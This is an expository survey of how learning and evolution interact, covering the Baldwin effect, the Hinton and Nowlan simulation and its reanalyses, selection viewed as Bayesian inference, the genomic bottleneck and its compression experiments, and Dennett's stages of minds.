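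*A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003) reported that larvae from populations selected for remembering where to lay eggs competed less well than larvae from control populations. The difference remained in crosses between populations within each group, so inbreeding was not the cause. The larvae were too young to lay eggs, so the ability put them at a disadvantage even before they could use it. The same trade-off appeared in later experiments, where flies that were selected to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age slowly, became worse at learning. Such trade-offs may explain why wild flies learn less well than they could. The ancestors of the selected flies had enough genetic variation to improve within 20 generations, but outside the laboratory the disadvantages of better learning had apparently outweighed the benefits.

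### The Baldwin effect

In the first row of the berry table, where red is always nourishing, the learner survives but does less well than the animal with the instinct. If a population of learners lives in such a world long enough, and a variant appears that prefers red from birth, the variant should spread. A behaviour that every generation used to learn would then be innate.

The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed a process of this kind in 1896, as did Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson named it the Baldwin effect in 1953. The result resembles the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which biologists associate with Lamarck, but the mechanism is ordinary natural selection. What an animal learns affects whether it passes on its genes but does not alter them.

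*Computational Explorations of the Baldwin Effect* (Downing, 2009) divides the process into two phases. In the first, animals whose genes bring them close to a useful behaviour can learn the rest, so they leave more descendants and the population moves closer to the behaviour. In the second, mutation and recombination produce some individuals that have the behaviour from birth. These individuals avoid the drawbacks of learning it, so they replace the learners. The second phase requires learning to have significant drawbacks and the useful behaviour to stay the same for many generations. If the useful behaviour changes, the second row of the table applies again, and learners keep their advantage.

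For most of a century, the idea was a verbal argument that few biologists took up. It was hard to test because animals that learn a lot tend to breed slowly.

### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

The computer scientists Hinton and Nowlan revived this idea with a simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). They chose a problem that should be almost impossible to solve by selection alone. Each simulated organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections. The network is useful only if all 20 are right, so an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none. With two options for each connection, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible arrangements, and selection cannot favor the ones that are nearly right.

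An organism has one gene for each connection, and each gene comes in three versions, or alleles. For simplicity, take 1 as the correct setting and 0 as the incorrect one. The third allele, ?, leaves the connection to learning. The simulation then runs as follows, with the numbers that Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives in his account of the model:

1. The program creates 1,000 organisms. Each gene is 1 with probability 0.25, 0 with probability 0.25 and ? with probability 0.5.
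2. Each organism makes up to 1,000 learning trials. On every trial it sets all its ? connections at random. If all 20 connections are then correct, it stops and keeps those settings.
3. The program assigns each organism a fitness, *F* = 1 + 19(1000 − *i*)/1000, where *i* is the number of the successful trial. An organism that never succeeds has *i* = 1000 and a fitness of 1. One that succeeds at trial 500 has a fitness of 10.5, and one with all 20 connections correct from birth has a fitness of 20.
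4. The program picks pairs of parents, with fitter organisms more likely to become parents. It cuts both parents' strings of genes at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other.
5. The offspring start again at step 2. They inherit their parents' ? alleles, but not the settings that their parents found.

An organism with ten ? alleles and ten 1s has ten open connections, which have 2^10, or 1,024, possible settings. Each trial therefore fails with probability 1023/1024. The chance that all 1,000 trials fail is (1023/1024)^1000, or about 0.38, so the organism succeeds about 62% of the time. Harvey calculated the expected fitness for each number of ? alleles when all the other alleles are correct.

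| ? alleles | Possible settings | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Correct from birth | 20.00 |
| 1 | 2 | Almost certain | 19.96 |
| 5 | 32 | Almost certain | 19.39 |
| 8 | 256 | 98% | 15.23 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 62% | 7.87 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 22% | 3.14 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3% | 1.29 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |

Without learning, the first row would have a fitness of 20 and everything else a fitness of 1. Learning turns that spike into a slope. An organism with 12 open connections has an advantage over one with 15, and one with 10 over both, so selection can favour improvements one at a time. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack with someone telling you when you are getting close.

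A single 0 allele makes success impossible. At the start, the probability that an organism has no 0 among its 20 genes is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, so only about three of the first thousand organisms have any chance. These have about 13 ? alleles on average, so most fail too. In Harvey's runs, successful organisms typically appeared between the fifth and fifteenth generations. Their fitness was close to 20 times that of the others, and within about ten more generations at least half of all the genes in the population came from the first successful one. The 0 alleles soon disappeared. By then the program had created some tens of thousands of organisms, while a random search would need about a million on average.

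But those organisms had made up to a million guesses in each generation. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge this, and their main claim is that a learning trial can help the search almost as much as a whole new organism, while taking far less time and energy.

### Why some connections stay open

The 1 alleles did not take over completely, and in Hinton and Nowlan's graph the share of ? alleles levelled off at around 45%. They explained that there is little selection pressure to remove the last few ? alleles, because an organism with only a few open connections finds the right settings almost at once. In the table, replacing the last ? with a 1 raises expected fitness only from 19.96 to 20, a gain of about 0.2%.

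Harvey showed that weak selection does not, in general, eventually eliminate the ? alleles, although Belew's early analysis of the model, *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* (1990), held that their share was falling slowly towards zero. The first successful organism owes its success to its accidental pattern of 1s and ?s, and that pattern spreads with it through the population, which biologists call hitch-hiking. Once nearly all organisms are about equally fit, allele frequencies change by chance from one generation to the next, a process called genetic drift. If every organism happens to carry ? at the same position, the 1 allele is lost there and cannot return without mutation. In Harvey's 20 runs of 500 generations each, the share of ? alleles ended between 6% and 20%, and in all but one run at least one position had become ? in every organism. He could not explain the much higher 45%,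 and suggested that it might reflect a quirk of the original program or a graph drawn by hand.

The explanations are compatible, since drift can decide the outcome only because selection against the last few ? alleles is so weak. A species whose members learn something quickly and with little loss of fitness may therefore go on learning it indefinitely, even if the lesson never changes.

### What the simulation demonstrated

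Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the famous graph did not show the Baldwin effect. In the graph, 0 alleles disappear while ? alleles remain common, which means only that selection favours the ability to learn. To show the effect, a simulation has to continue until the ? alleles have gone too and every organism has the solution from birth. They ran the model to the end between 100,000 and 100 million times for each combination of settings. With the original settings, the fully innate solution took over in only 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations.

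Without learning, they estimated the chance at about 9 in 100 million. This figure is rough because it comes from extending a curve fitted to easier cases, but the chance with learning is more than a million times higher. The effect is real in the model, although the original paper had not shown it.

How impressive the gap is depends on which alleles the non-learners start with. An earlier paper, *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014), started them with half of all alleles correct. Hinton and Nowlan had supposed that even if a perfect organism arose, mating would break up its set of genes, and the biologist John Maynard Smith had agreed. Santos and colleagues calculated how often the set would survive. Suppose the perfect organism supplies the genes before the cut and its partner supplies the rest. If the partner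 supplies one gene, it has the right allele with probability 1/2. If it supplies two, the probability that both are right is 1/4, and so on. These probabilities add up to almost exactly 1, and the 19 possible cuts are equally likely, so a mating produces a perfect offspring about one time in 19. The perfect organism has a fitness of 20, so it mates often enough to have about two perfect offspring, and their number then grows from generation to generation. In populations of 1,000, the perfect set of genes took over in about 17% of runs without any learning.

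The two results differ because a perfect organism has to arise before it can spread. About one random organism in a million is perfect when half of the alleles are correct, but only about one in a trillion is when a quarter are correct, as in the original simulation. Fontanari and Santos found that learning lowered the odds of an innate solution when correct alleles were common and ? alleles rare, but raised them enormously when correct alleles were scarce. So learning helps most with adaptations that a population is very unlikely to find by chance.

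In the earlier paper, a population of 100,000 non-learners, starting with half of their alleles correct, found the solution about as fast as Hinton and Nowlan's 1,000 learners with up to 1,000 guesses each. Each additional organism therefore helped the search about as much as ten guesses. Since raising an animal takes far more than ten times the effort of trying something once, this supports the claim that learning is an efficient way to search, but not the claim that the problem can't be solved without it.

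The second phase works best with a moderate amount of learning. Fontanari and Santos found that the innate solution took over most often when organisms had about 256 (2^8) trials each. With many more trials, learning is so easy that being born with the solution gives hardly any advantage, and with far fewer, almost no organism finds it. When they made the number of trials heritable, selection favoured organisms with large allowances, because fitness in the model rises with the number of trials left over. These allowances benefited each organism but made the population less likely ever to do without learning.

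### Slopes, and knowing when to stop

Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged the main limit of their argument, which is that learning guides evolution in this way only where selection would otherwise find no path. If each small step towards a complex trait is already useful, selection can produce the trait without help, and biologists who think most of nature is like that find the Baldwin effect of little interest. Fontanari and Santos are among them. They doubt that structures which are useless until complete exist in nature, and hold that complex organs evolved from simpler ones that were already useful, perhaps for something else. Against this view, Hinton and Nowlan argue that evolution's success shows that paths of useful steps exist, but not that they would exist without learning and development, because real organisms have always had some capacity to adjust. This is hard to settle by observation,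 since it concerns how evolution would have gone for creatures that could not adjust at all.

Another limit is that the simulated organism must be able to recognise success, because it stops guessing when it has found the right settings. In animals, this ability depends on the built-in rewards described in the previous section, so those rewards must exist before learning can guide evolution. Hinton and Nowlan add in a footnote that some traits now inherited may once have been goals that an animal's ancestors pursued.

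*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990) also argues that random guessing is hardly learning, since the organism gains nothing from its failures. This is true of the simulation, but it does not count against the conclusion, because an animal that could tell when it was getting closer to a solution would succeed in fewer trials, even if it started further away.

Guessing is not essential. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, kept the 20 genes but removed the ? allele and let organisms pool their abilities. He put 1,024 organisms into random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member has a 1. Failed groups reshuffle up to 20 times per generation, and organisms whose group succeeds early are more likely to breed. At the start, each gene is 1 with probability 0.3, so a single organism has about a three in 100 billion chance of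 having a 1 for all 20 genes, while about one group in 256 succeeds.

The average number of 1s rose quickly from six to 16, then slowly towards 20. The rise slowed for the same reason that the ? alleles persisted. When organisms average 16 correct genes, about 97% of groups succeed, so more correct genes add little advantage. When Houghton gave an extra advantage to individuals that had all 20, the average rose quickly to 20. He presents the model as an illustration, not a proof, and notes that it applies only where animals with different parts of an ability can benefit from each other. It would not apply to eyes, because four animals that each have part of an eye still cannot see. Hunting or keeping watch is more plausible, because one animal may notice prey that another can catch. Learning from others, where the skill itself passes from one animal to another, is a different process and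 belongs with the history of human culture.

### Evidence from living animals

A model can show that the Baldwin effect is possible, but not that it has happened. More than a century after Baldwin wrote, Santos and colleagues found no clear case in nature. One candidate was a population of dark-eyed juncos, North American songbirds, that colonised coastal California. The biologists Pamela Yeh and Trevor Price argued that the birds' ability to adjust their breeding season to the new conditions helped the population establish itself, which would be the first phase of the effect. They did not show that the new breeding season had become genetically fixed, which would be the second phase.

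In the 1950s, Conrad Waddington came close to producing the second phase in the laboratory. He exposed fruit-fly pupae to heat, which caused some of them to develop wings with a broken cross-vein, and bred from those flies. After about 14 generations, some flies developed such wings without heat, so a response to the environment had become innate. Waddington called this genetic assimilation. But he chose the parents himself, and no learning was involved. Santos and colleagues warn against equating his result with the Baldwin effect.

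Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, directly tested how an opportunity to learn affected the evolution of flies' inborn preference for one place to lay eggs over another. Learning sped up the genetic change in some conditions and slowed it in others.

Theory can account for both results. Suppose that, without learning, a fly with a weak inborn preference has a fitness of 1.0 and one with a strong preference has a fitness of 1.2. If learning helps the second fly more, and raises the two values to 1.1 and 1.8, the advantage of the strong preference grows from 20% to about 64%, and selection acts faster. This happens on the slope in Hinton and Nowlan's model, where only organisms that are already close to the solution can learn the rest. If learning helps the first fly more, and raises the values to 1.9 and 2.0,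 the advantage shrinks to about 5%. Selection then acts more slowly, because learning makes up for most of the genetic difference. Learning therefore speeds up evolution when it gives more help to organisms whose genes are already nearly right, and slows it when it gives more help to the others.

### From connections to abilities

The remaining difficulty is specific to brains. In the simulation each gene sets one connection, so a few different alleles are enough for descendants to inherit anything an organism can learn. Hinton and Nowlan did not believe that real genes work this way, but they thought their argument would still hold if each gene influenced many connections. Downing is less sure, because the second phase requires that a small change in the genes can produce roughly the change that learning produced, and he thinks brain development severely scrambles this relation. Humans have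 around 100 trillion brain connections but only a few tens of thousands of genes. A learned skill consists of small changes in many of those connections, and no gene corresponds to the skill.

Downing suggests that a weaker version of the effect could survive. A chess player who memorises openings changes particular connections in brain areas such as the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. No mutation could reproduce those changes. But a mutation might alter the level of some chemical signal throughout the basal ganglia, and a child who inherited it might be good at remembering sequences of any kind, though it would know no chess. He treats language similarly. Its words have no counterpart in the genes, but the ability to acquire them may. The flies that evolved over 40 generations to learn more readily about odours or colours are a modest example of selection acting on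 the ability to learn.

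## Evolution as a kind of learning, and what the genome can carry

Selection can improve an animal's ability to learn, as it did in the fruit flies. Some biologists and computer scientists go further and treat selection itself as a kind of learning, in which a population gains information about its surroundings and stores it in genes. If the comparison holds, theorems about learning should help explain what evolution can produce. But a genome is small, which limits how much information about building a brain it can carry.

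### Selection and Bayes' rule

Suppose that a population contains several types, each of which breeds true. Write *x* for a type's share of the population, *w* for its fitness and *w̄* for the mean fitness. The replicator equation gives the type's share in the next generation:

*x*′ = *x* · *w* / *w̄*

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* in the light of evidence *E*:

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H*) · P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E*)

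P(*H*) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(*E* | *H*), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*E*) is the average likelihood over all hypotheses. Both rules multiply an old share by a score and divide by the average score, so the new shares still add to 1. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) independently pointed out the match.

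The table sets two types with fitness 2 and 1 beside two diseases that produce a certain symptom in 80% and 40% of patients.

| Selection | Two types | Bayes' rule | Two diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares | 1/2 and 1/2 | Probabilities before the symptom | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Fitness | 2 and 1 | Likelihood of the symptom | 0.8 and 0.4 |
| Mean fitness | 1.5 | Average likelihood | 0.6 |
| New shares | 2/3 and 1/3 | Probabilities after the symptom | 2/3 and 1/3 |

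After ten generations the fitter type outnumbers the other by 1,024 to 1. Similarly, ten independent symptoms of the same strength would make one disease 1,024 times as probable as the other.

The match is exact, but it doesn't show that a population reasons as a doctor does. A doctor has ideas about what is wrong with the patient and can plan next month's treatment, while a population has only its current proportions, which reflect what has worked so far. Its members need no model of the world, and a type gains nothing now from being useful in the next ice age. Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that many things that grow in proportion to their size follow the same equation. Money in two savings accounts with different interest rates is an example, and we wouldn't say that the accounts are learning about the economy.

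Bayes' rule is also the narrower of the two. Harper notes that a type's fitness may depend on how common it is, as the sickle-cell gene's does, whereas the likelihood that a disease causes a symptom does not depend on how many doctors believe the patient has the disease.

Mutation weakens the parallel further because it can introduce new types. The replicator equation can't do this, just as Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Mutation also changes the shares of existing types. Suppose that 1% of each type's offspring belong to the other type. The fitter type's share is then 0.99 × 2/3 + 0.01 × 1/3, or 66.3% instead of 66.7%. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) and later work reviewed in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics* (2024) therefore compare evolution with filtering,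 the method a navigator uses to track a moving ship. The navigator allows for the ship's movement, which spreads probability over more positions, and then takes a bearing, which narrows the range. Mutation corresponds to the spreading and selection to the narrowing.

Chance is harder to account for, because the replicator equation assumes an infinite population, in which a fitter type always gains. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a single new mutant with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of becoming established, because it will probably die out through bad luck while it is still rare.

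Iacovacci prefers to describe evolution as a series of experiments. A mutant offspring is the treated subject, and its parent, which has the same genes apart from the mutation, is the control. For asexual organisms in a constant environment, he shows that mean fitness changes by

Δ*w̄* = Var(*w*)/*w̄* + E[*w*τ]/*w̄*

where Var(*w*) is the variance in fitness and τ is the average effect of mutation on the fitness of a type's offspring. In the example with 1% mutation, selection adds 0.25/1.5, or about 0.167, and mutation subtracts about 0.003, so mean fitness rises from 1.5 to about 1.663. This description includes the source of new types, which the Bayesian one omits. It is still partly a metaphor, since no experimenter compares the offspring with the parent.

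### Which rules evolution can find

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which rules evolution can find in a reasonable time. In *Evolvability* (2009), he treats an organism as a rule that links inputs to responses, such as a rule for whether a cell makes an enzyme given which chemicals are present. In each generation, a limited number of variants of the current rule arise. Selection keeps one that does better on average over the conditions it meets or, if there is none, one that does about as well. Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any rule in the class, and if the generations, variants and trials it needs grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. With 40 inputs, for example, a number that grows as the square of the inputs is 1,600, while one that doubles with each input is more than a trillion.

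Evolution is a restricted kind of learning because selection acts only on a variant's overall performance, whereas a pupil can learn from the answer to each question.

Sometimes the score alone is enough for evolution to reach the right rule. Suppose a cell should make an enzyme only when chemicals A and B are both present, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. A cell that always makes the enzyme is right 25% of the time. One that makes it whenever A is present is right 75% of the time, and one that requires both is always right, so each added requirement improves the score. Valiant proved that rules of this kind, which require everything on some list, are evolvable under these conditions.

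Now suppose the cell should make the enzyme only when an odd number of the chemicals on a list are present. With 20 chemicals there are 2^20 possible lists. A cell that uses the wrong list is right exactly half the time, even if its list differs from the correct one by a single chemical, so selection has no slope to follow, as in Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning. A learner that sees the right answer for individual cases can solve the problem easily, because each case supplies one equation about the list, and 20 independent equations are enough to identify it. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that the evolvable rules are exactly those that a learner could find from only how well its guesses correlated with the right answers.

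The proof does not rule out an organism that follows an odd-number rule. Its ancestors may have started close to the rule, or the intermediate stages may have been useful for something else. Evolution can also produce an animal that remembers individual cases, and such an animal could learn rules that selection alone would be very unlikely to find.

### Development that generalises

Learning is most useful when it carries over to new cases. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, compares a nervous system that recognises only the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises snakes in general. Selection cannot favour general recognition for the sake of snakes that no ancestor has met. Watson and Szathmáry (2016), in *How Can Evolution Learn?*, argue that learning theory may nevertheless explain how populations become better at adapting. A learner cannot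 see the future either, but it can do well on new problems that share a structure with old ones.

The proposed mechanism is the way genes regulate each other as a body develops. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) uses limbs as an example. If each leg's length varies independently, an animal needs several mutations to become taller, and one with only some of them may limp. If selection has favoured links between the genes for different legs, one mutation can lengthen all the legs. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, when selection strengthens links between traits that work well together, the process is equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network strengthens connections between units whose joint activity brings reward.

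Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested the idea in a simulation. Their organisms resembled insects with four body features, such as antennae and front wings, each with two useful forms. They selected in turn for three target body plans from a family of eight that combined these forms differently. They then gave the evolved gene networks random starting conditions to see which bodies developed.

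The result depended on how often the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the networks produced a single compromise body that had never been a target. When it changed every four million generations, they produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, they produced all three targets and, less often, three new members of the family. This bias towards past targets corresponds to over-fitting in machine learning, where a network memorises its training examples at the expense of new cases.

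Programmers reduce over-fitting by adding noise to the examples or by penalising complicated networks. Noise in the environment and a penalty on strong links between genes each helped the simulated organisms slightly. When every link lowered fitness by the same amount, the networks evolved few links and produced all eight body plans, including five that had never been targets. Too large a penalty stopped the networks from learning anything.

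No foresight was necessary, because an organism with fewer links had an immediate advantage. But Kouvaris and colleagues had built every target from the same parts, so past targets were bound to be a good guide to new ones. We cannot tell from the simulation how often natural environments repeat themselves in this way.

### Learning at every level

In *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019) extend the Bayesian parallel to selection among groups as well as individuals. In *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) go much further by treating fitness as the counterpart of a loss, the number that training reduces. They set the loss equal to −*T* log φ, where φ is fitness and *T* is a constant, so high fitness means low loss.

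In the theory of Vanchurin and colleagues, any complex learning system develops parts that change at different speeds. An animal's surroundings may change within seconds, its body responds over minutes or hours, and its genome changes over many generations. The slow parts act as long-term memory for the fast ones. Information passes quickly from genome to body when an organism responds to its environment, and slowly from body to genome through mutation and selection. They suggest that life began when the slowest parts became digital, as in RNA, and so could be copied accurately. They apply the same principles to atoms and galaxies, and describe the universe as a learning system.

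*Evolution is driven by natural autoencoding* objects that evolution does not compute fitness, use a loss function or optimise anything. The objection about computing is weak, since a ball rolls downhill without calculating its height. The objection about optimising is stronger, because when fitness depends on what others do, as in rock, paper, scissors, types can replace each other in an endless cycle without the population improving by any fixed standard.

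Vanchurin and colleagues call their theory an outline and present no data, and *Neural network properties of hydrophilic polymers* reports that few researchers accept their view. Because the theory applies to galaxies as well as animals, it also needs further assumptions to explain why only some lineages evolved brains. Valiant's work and the gene-network simulations are narrower, but they make claims that evidence could show to be wrong.

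### How much a genome can hold

A base pair in DNA can take four forms, so it carries at most two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs:

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits

The genome holds about 750 megabytes, or roughly one compact disc, as *Lost in translation* notes. This is an upper limit on what it can specify about the brain, because much of the genome may have no function and the rest has to build the whole body.

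A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 10^14 connections. To list the connections one by one, under the neuron each comes from, a genome would have to name the neuron each goes to. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits:

10^14 × 36 = 3.6 × 10^15 bits

A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times as long as the genome, even without recording how strong each connection is. Storing only one bit per connection would still take about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

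Small nervous systems don't have this problem. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and therefore about 91,000 (302 × 302) possible connections, while its genome holds up to 200 million bits.

*Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional organisation must differ from person to person, but this does not follow from the numbers alone. The numbers imply only that the genome cannot specify an arbitrary set of connections. It could still specify a huge network that follows regular rules. For example, the short rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces the same grid every time, however large the grid is. The genome can also leave the details to chance or experience.

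The neuroscientist Anthony Zador drew a different conclusion in *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019). He called the genome's small capacity a "genomic bottleneck" and argued that genes must carry compressed rules for wiring a brain, which supply much of what animals can do and which learning builds on. Newly hatched spiders can hunt and a foal can stand within hours, before either could have learned much by trial and error. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of hatchling turtles heading for the sea.

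### Squeezing a network through a genome

The difficulty for Zador's argument is that simple rules usually produce repetitive structures, and a grid cannot build a web. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, with Zador among them, tested whether short rules could specify a network that performs a particular task. They used a large network to stand for the brain and a much smaller one to stand for the genome. Each unit in the large network has a binary label, which stands for the molecular tags on a nerve cell. The method works as follows:

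1. The researchers give the large network random weights and train it briefly on a task.
2. They train the small network to take the labels of any two units and predict the weight of the connection between them.
3. They use the small network to generate a complete new set of weights for the large one.
4. They repeat the training and the compression, 500 times in the case of handwritten digits, and then test the large network straight after step 3, before any further training.

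The large network for digits had 636,010 adjustable numbers, and the genome network had as few as 613. Random guessing would score 10% in all three rows below.

| Task | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour pictures in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

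Shuffling the generated weights reduced the score on digits to chance, so the pattern of connections mattered as well as the overall mix of strong and weak ones. In the video game BeamRider, networks with generated weights played almost as well as trained ones from the first game, even after 3,570-fold compression. But training only doubled the score of a random network, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

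Compression also changed what the networks learned. A simulated cheetah that learned from scratch often moved forward by tumbling or sliding on its back, which earned as much reward as running. Networks generated by the small genome ran normally and adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by 50%. In image recognition, the early layers of a compressed network helped it learn a new set of images, but the last layers slowed learning. Zador's idea that a small genome keeps what is generally useful therefore holds for only some parts of a network.

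The brain would need about 600 times as much compression as the digit network achieved. Shuvaev and colleagues note that their method could compress larger networks further, because the label for each unit lengthens only slowly as the network grows. Ten binary digits can distinguish about a thousand units, and 30 can distinguish about a billion. This does not show that such a large network would work.

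The simulation also differs from evolution in that the genome network copies weights the large network has learned, so acquired skills pass to the next generation. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is Lamarckian, but they expect natural selection to reach a similar result through the Baldwin effect.

Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed that shortcut. Each network inherited its parent's starting weights with small random changes, but nothing its parent had learned. It then learned for a while and reproduced according to how well it performed afterward. After 2,000 generations, the networks were no better at balancing a pole before training than networks with random weights. On another task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, 4,000 generations of evolution reduced the training needed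 from 1,597 passes through the data to 148.

Shuvaev and colleagues had found the opposite. Their networks started out skilled but then improved no faster than an ordinary network with the same score. The results probably differ because Shuvaev and colleagues selected networks that performed well before training, while Midler and Vazquez scored theirs only after learning. A foal that must run on its first day is closer to the first case, and a human infant whose parents feed it for years is closer to the second. Editors at the journal eLife called Midler and Vazquez's evidence incomplete. The networks in that study also inherited every weight, so the experiment involved no bottleneck.

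### Fitting experience directly

Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein put much more weight on experience in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020). They argue that brains, like large artificial networks, can handle new cases without discovering simple underlying rules. A brain with enough adjustable connections and a dense enough sample of experience can fit the sample itself and then interpolate, relying on similar cases it has already met.

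Suppose someone drops a ball a thousand times from heights between one and ten metres and draws a flexible curve through the falling times. The curve will give an accurate time for 5.37 metres without any knowledge of gravity, but it may be badly wrong for 200 metres. A physicist's formula works for both. Hasson and colleagues think that most perception and action resembles the curve, and that this is good enough because people rarely leave the range they have sampled. They compare this with evolution, which also fits organisms to their surroundings without any understanding of how those surroundings work.

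The quantities support their view. Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, it sends as many bits in ten minutes as the genome can hold, and 3.6 × 10^15 bits in about 11 years of continuous viewing. But much of that is repetition, because one moment looks much like the next, whereas selection has tested the genome's contents over many generations.

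Hasson and colleagues accept that evolution supplies the brain's basic structure, and Zador accepts that animals learn. They disagree about how much of a particular skill comes from each. Many familiar findings cannot settle this. For example, people are poor at recognising upside-down faces, but either learning or evolution could explain this, because both they and their ancestors saw few such faces.

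Better evidence comes from cases where ancestral and individual experience differ. A skill that an animal's ancestors needed, but that the animal itself has had no chance to practise, must be largely innate. Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra studied such a case in 2013. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, while closely related deer mice dig short ones without one. Mice raised in laboratory cages still dug their own species' kind of burrow when they got soil. By crossing the two species, the researchers linked the escape tunnel to one region of the genome and the length of the entrance to three. Reading, by contrast, is evidence for learning. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for selection to have built a brain area for it, but people who learn to read develop a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words.

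Face recognition is harder to classify, because faces mattered to our ancestors and every infant sees thousands of them. Yoichi Sugita (2008) raised monkeys for up to two years without letting them see a face, and found that they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2017) also kept young monkeys from seeing faces, but their monkeys did not prefer faces, looked more at hands, and failed to develop the patches of cortex that respond to faces in other monkeys.

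## How abilities accumulated

Every ability an animal has, whether inherited or learned, appeared at some stage in its lineage and may have depended on earlier abilities. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to put these stages in order. They broadly agree about the early stages but disagree about whether the later ones form a single sequence. A related dispute is whether human intelligence became general by adding up many specialised abilities or by improving a general ability that other animals share.

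### Dennett's creatures

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ordered minds by how they generate alternatives and test them. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes four kinds of creature as the storeys of a tower:

1. Darwinian creatures have a fixed design. Mutation and recombination generate variants, and the environment eliminates those that do badly.
2. Skinnerian creatures, after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try out different actions and repeat the ones that bring reward.
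3. Popperian creatures, after the philosopher Karl Popper, test actions in an internal model of the world and discard the bad ones before carrying them out.
4. Gregorian creatures, after the psychologist Richard Gregory, improve their internal tests with tools that others designed, above all words.

Suppose that a poisonous mushroom spreads into a forest. Among Darwinian creatures, those that like the mushroom die and those that dislike it survive to breed. A Skinnerian creature eats some, feels ill and, if it survives, avoids the mushroom afterwards. A Popperian creature might see a sick animal beside a half-eaten mushroom and work out that it should not eat one. A Gregorian creature can look the mushroom up in a field guide. Dawkins also described a progression from fixed responses through trial and error to simulation, and Dennett adds a stage for culture.

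The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck objected that Dennett had not explained how one kind of creature could evolve into the next. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) accepts this, calls the four kinds "deliberately oversimplified", and sketches a gradual path from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures. At the intermediate stage, the animal has a good or bad feeling about an option before it acts, so it can reject the option without working out the consequences. His example is the taste aversion that Garcia and Koelling found in rats. The rat behaves much as if it had reasoned about the cause of its illness, but it will also avoid a harmless food if something else made it ill.

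### Where the tower branches

If abilities form a tower, every animal that has a later one should also have the earlier ones. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) compared this prediction with what biologists know about learning in different animals. He found that Dennett had left out classical conditioning, a stage between the Darwinian and the Skinnerian in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food without having to try anything out.

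Classical conditioning needs only a simple circuit. Suppose one nerve cell detects food, another detects a bell, and a third starts salivation. The food cell can already make the salivation cell fire, but the bell cell has only a weak connection to it. When the bell and the food come together, the bell cell and the salivation cell are active at the same time, and connections between cells that fire together tend to strengthen. Eventually the bell alone can start salivation. Learning by trial and error is more demanding, because the results of an action have to affect the circuits that produced it.

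The distribution of the two abilities fits this difference. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 review by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng, which lists classical conditioning in nearly every group of bilaterians (animals with a left and a right side), even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has a tiny nervous system. A 1975 study also reported it in a sea anemone, which is not a bilaterian. Researchers have found trial-and-error learning in vertebrates, bees, crabs, crickets and some molluscs, but not clearly in any worm. All the groups that learn by trial and error can also learn by classical conditioning, but not vice versa. The evidence is incomplete because experimenters may have used the wrong stimulus and journals seldom publish failures.

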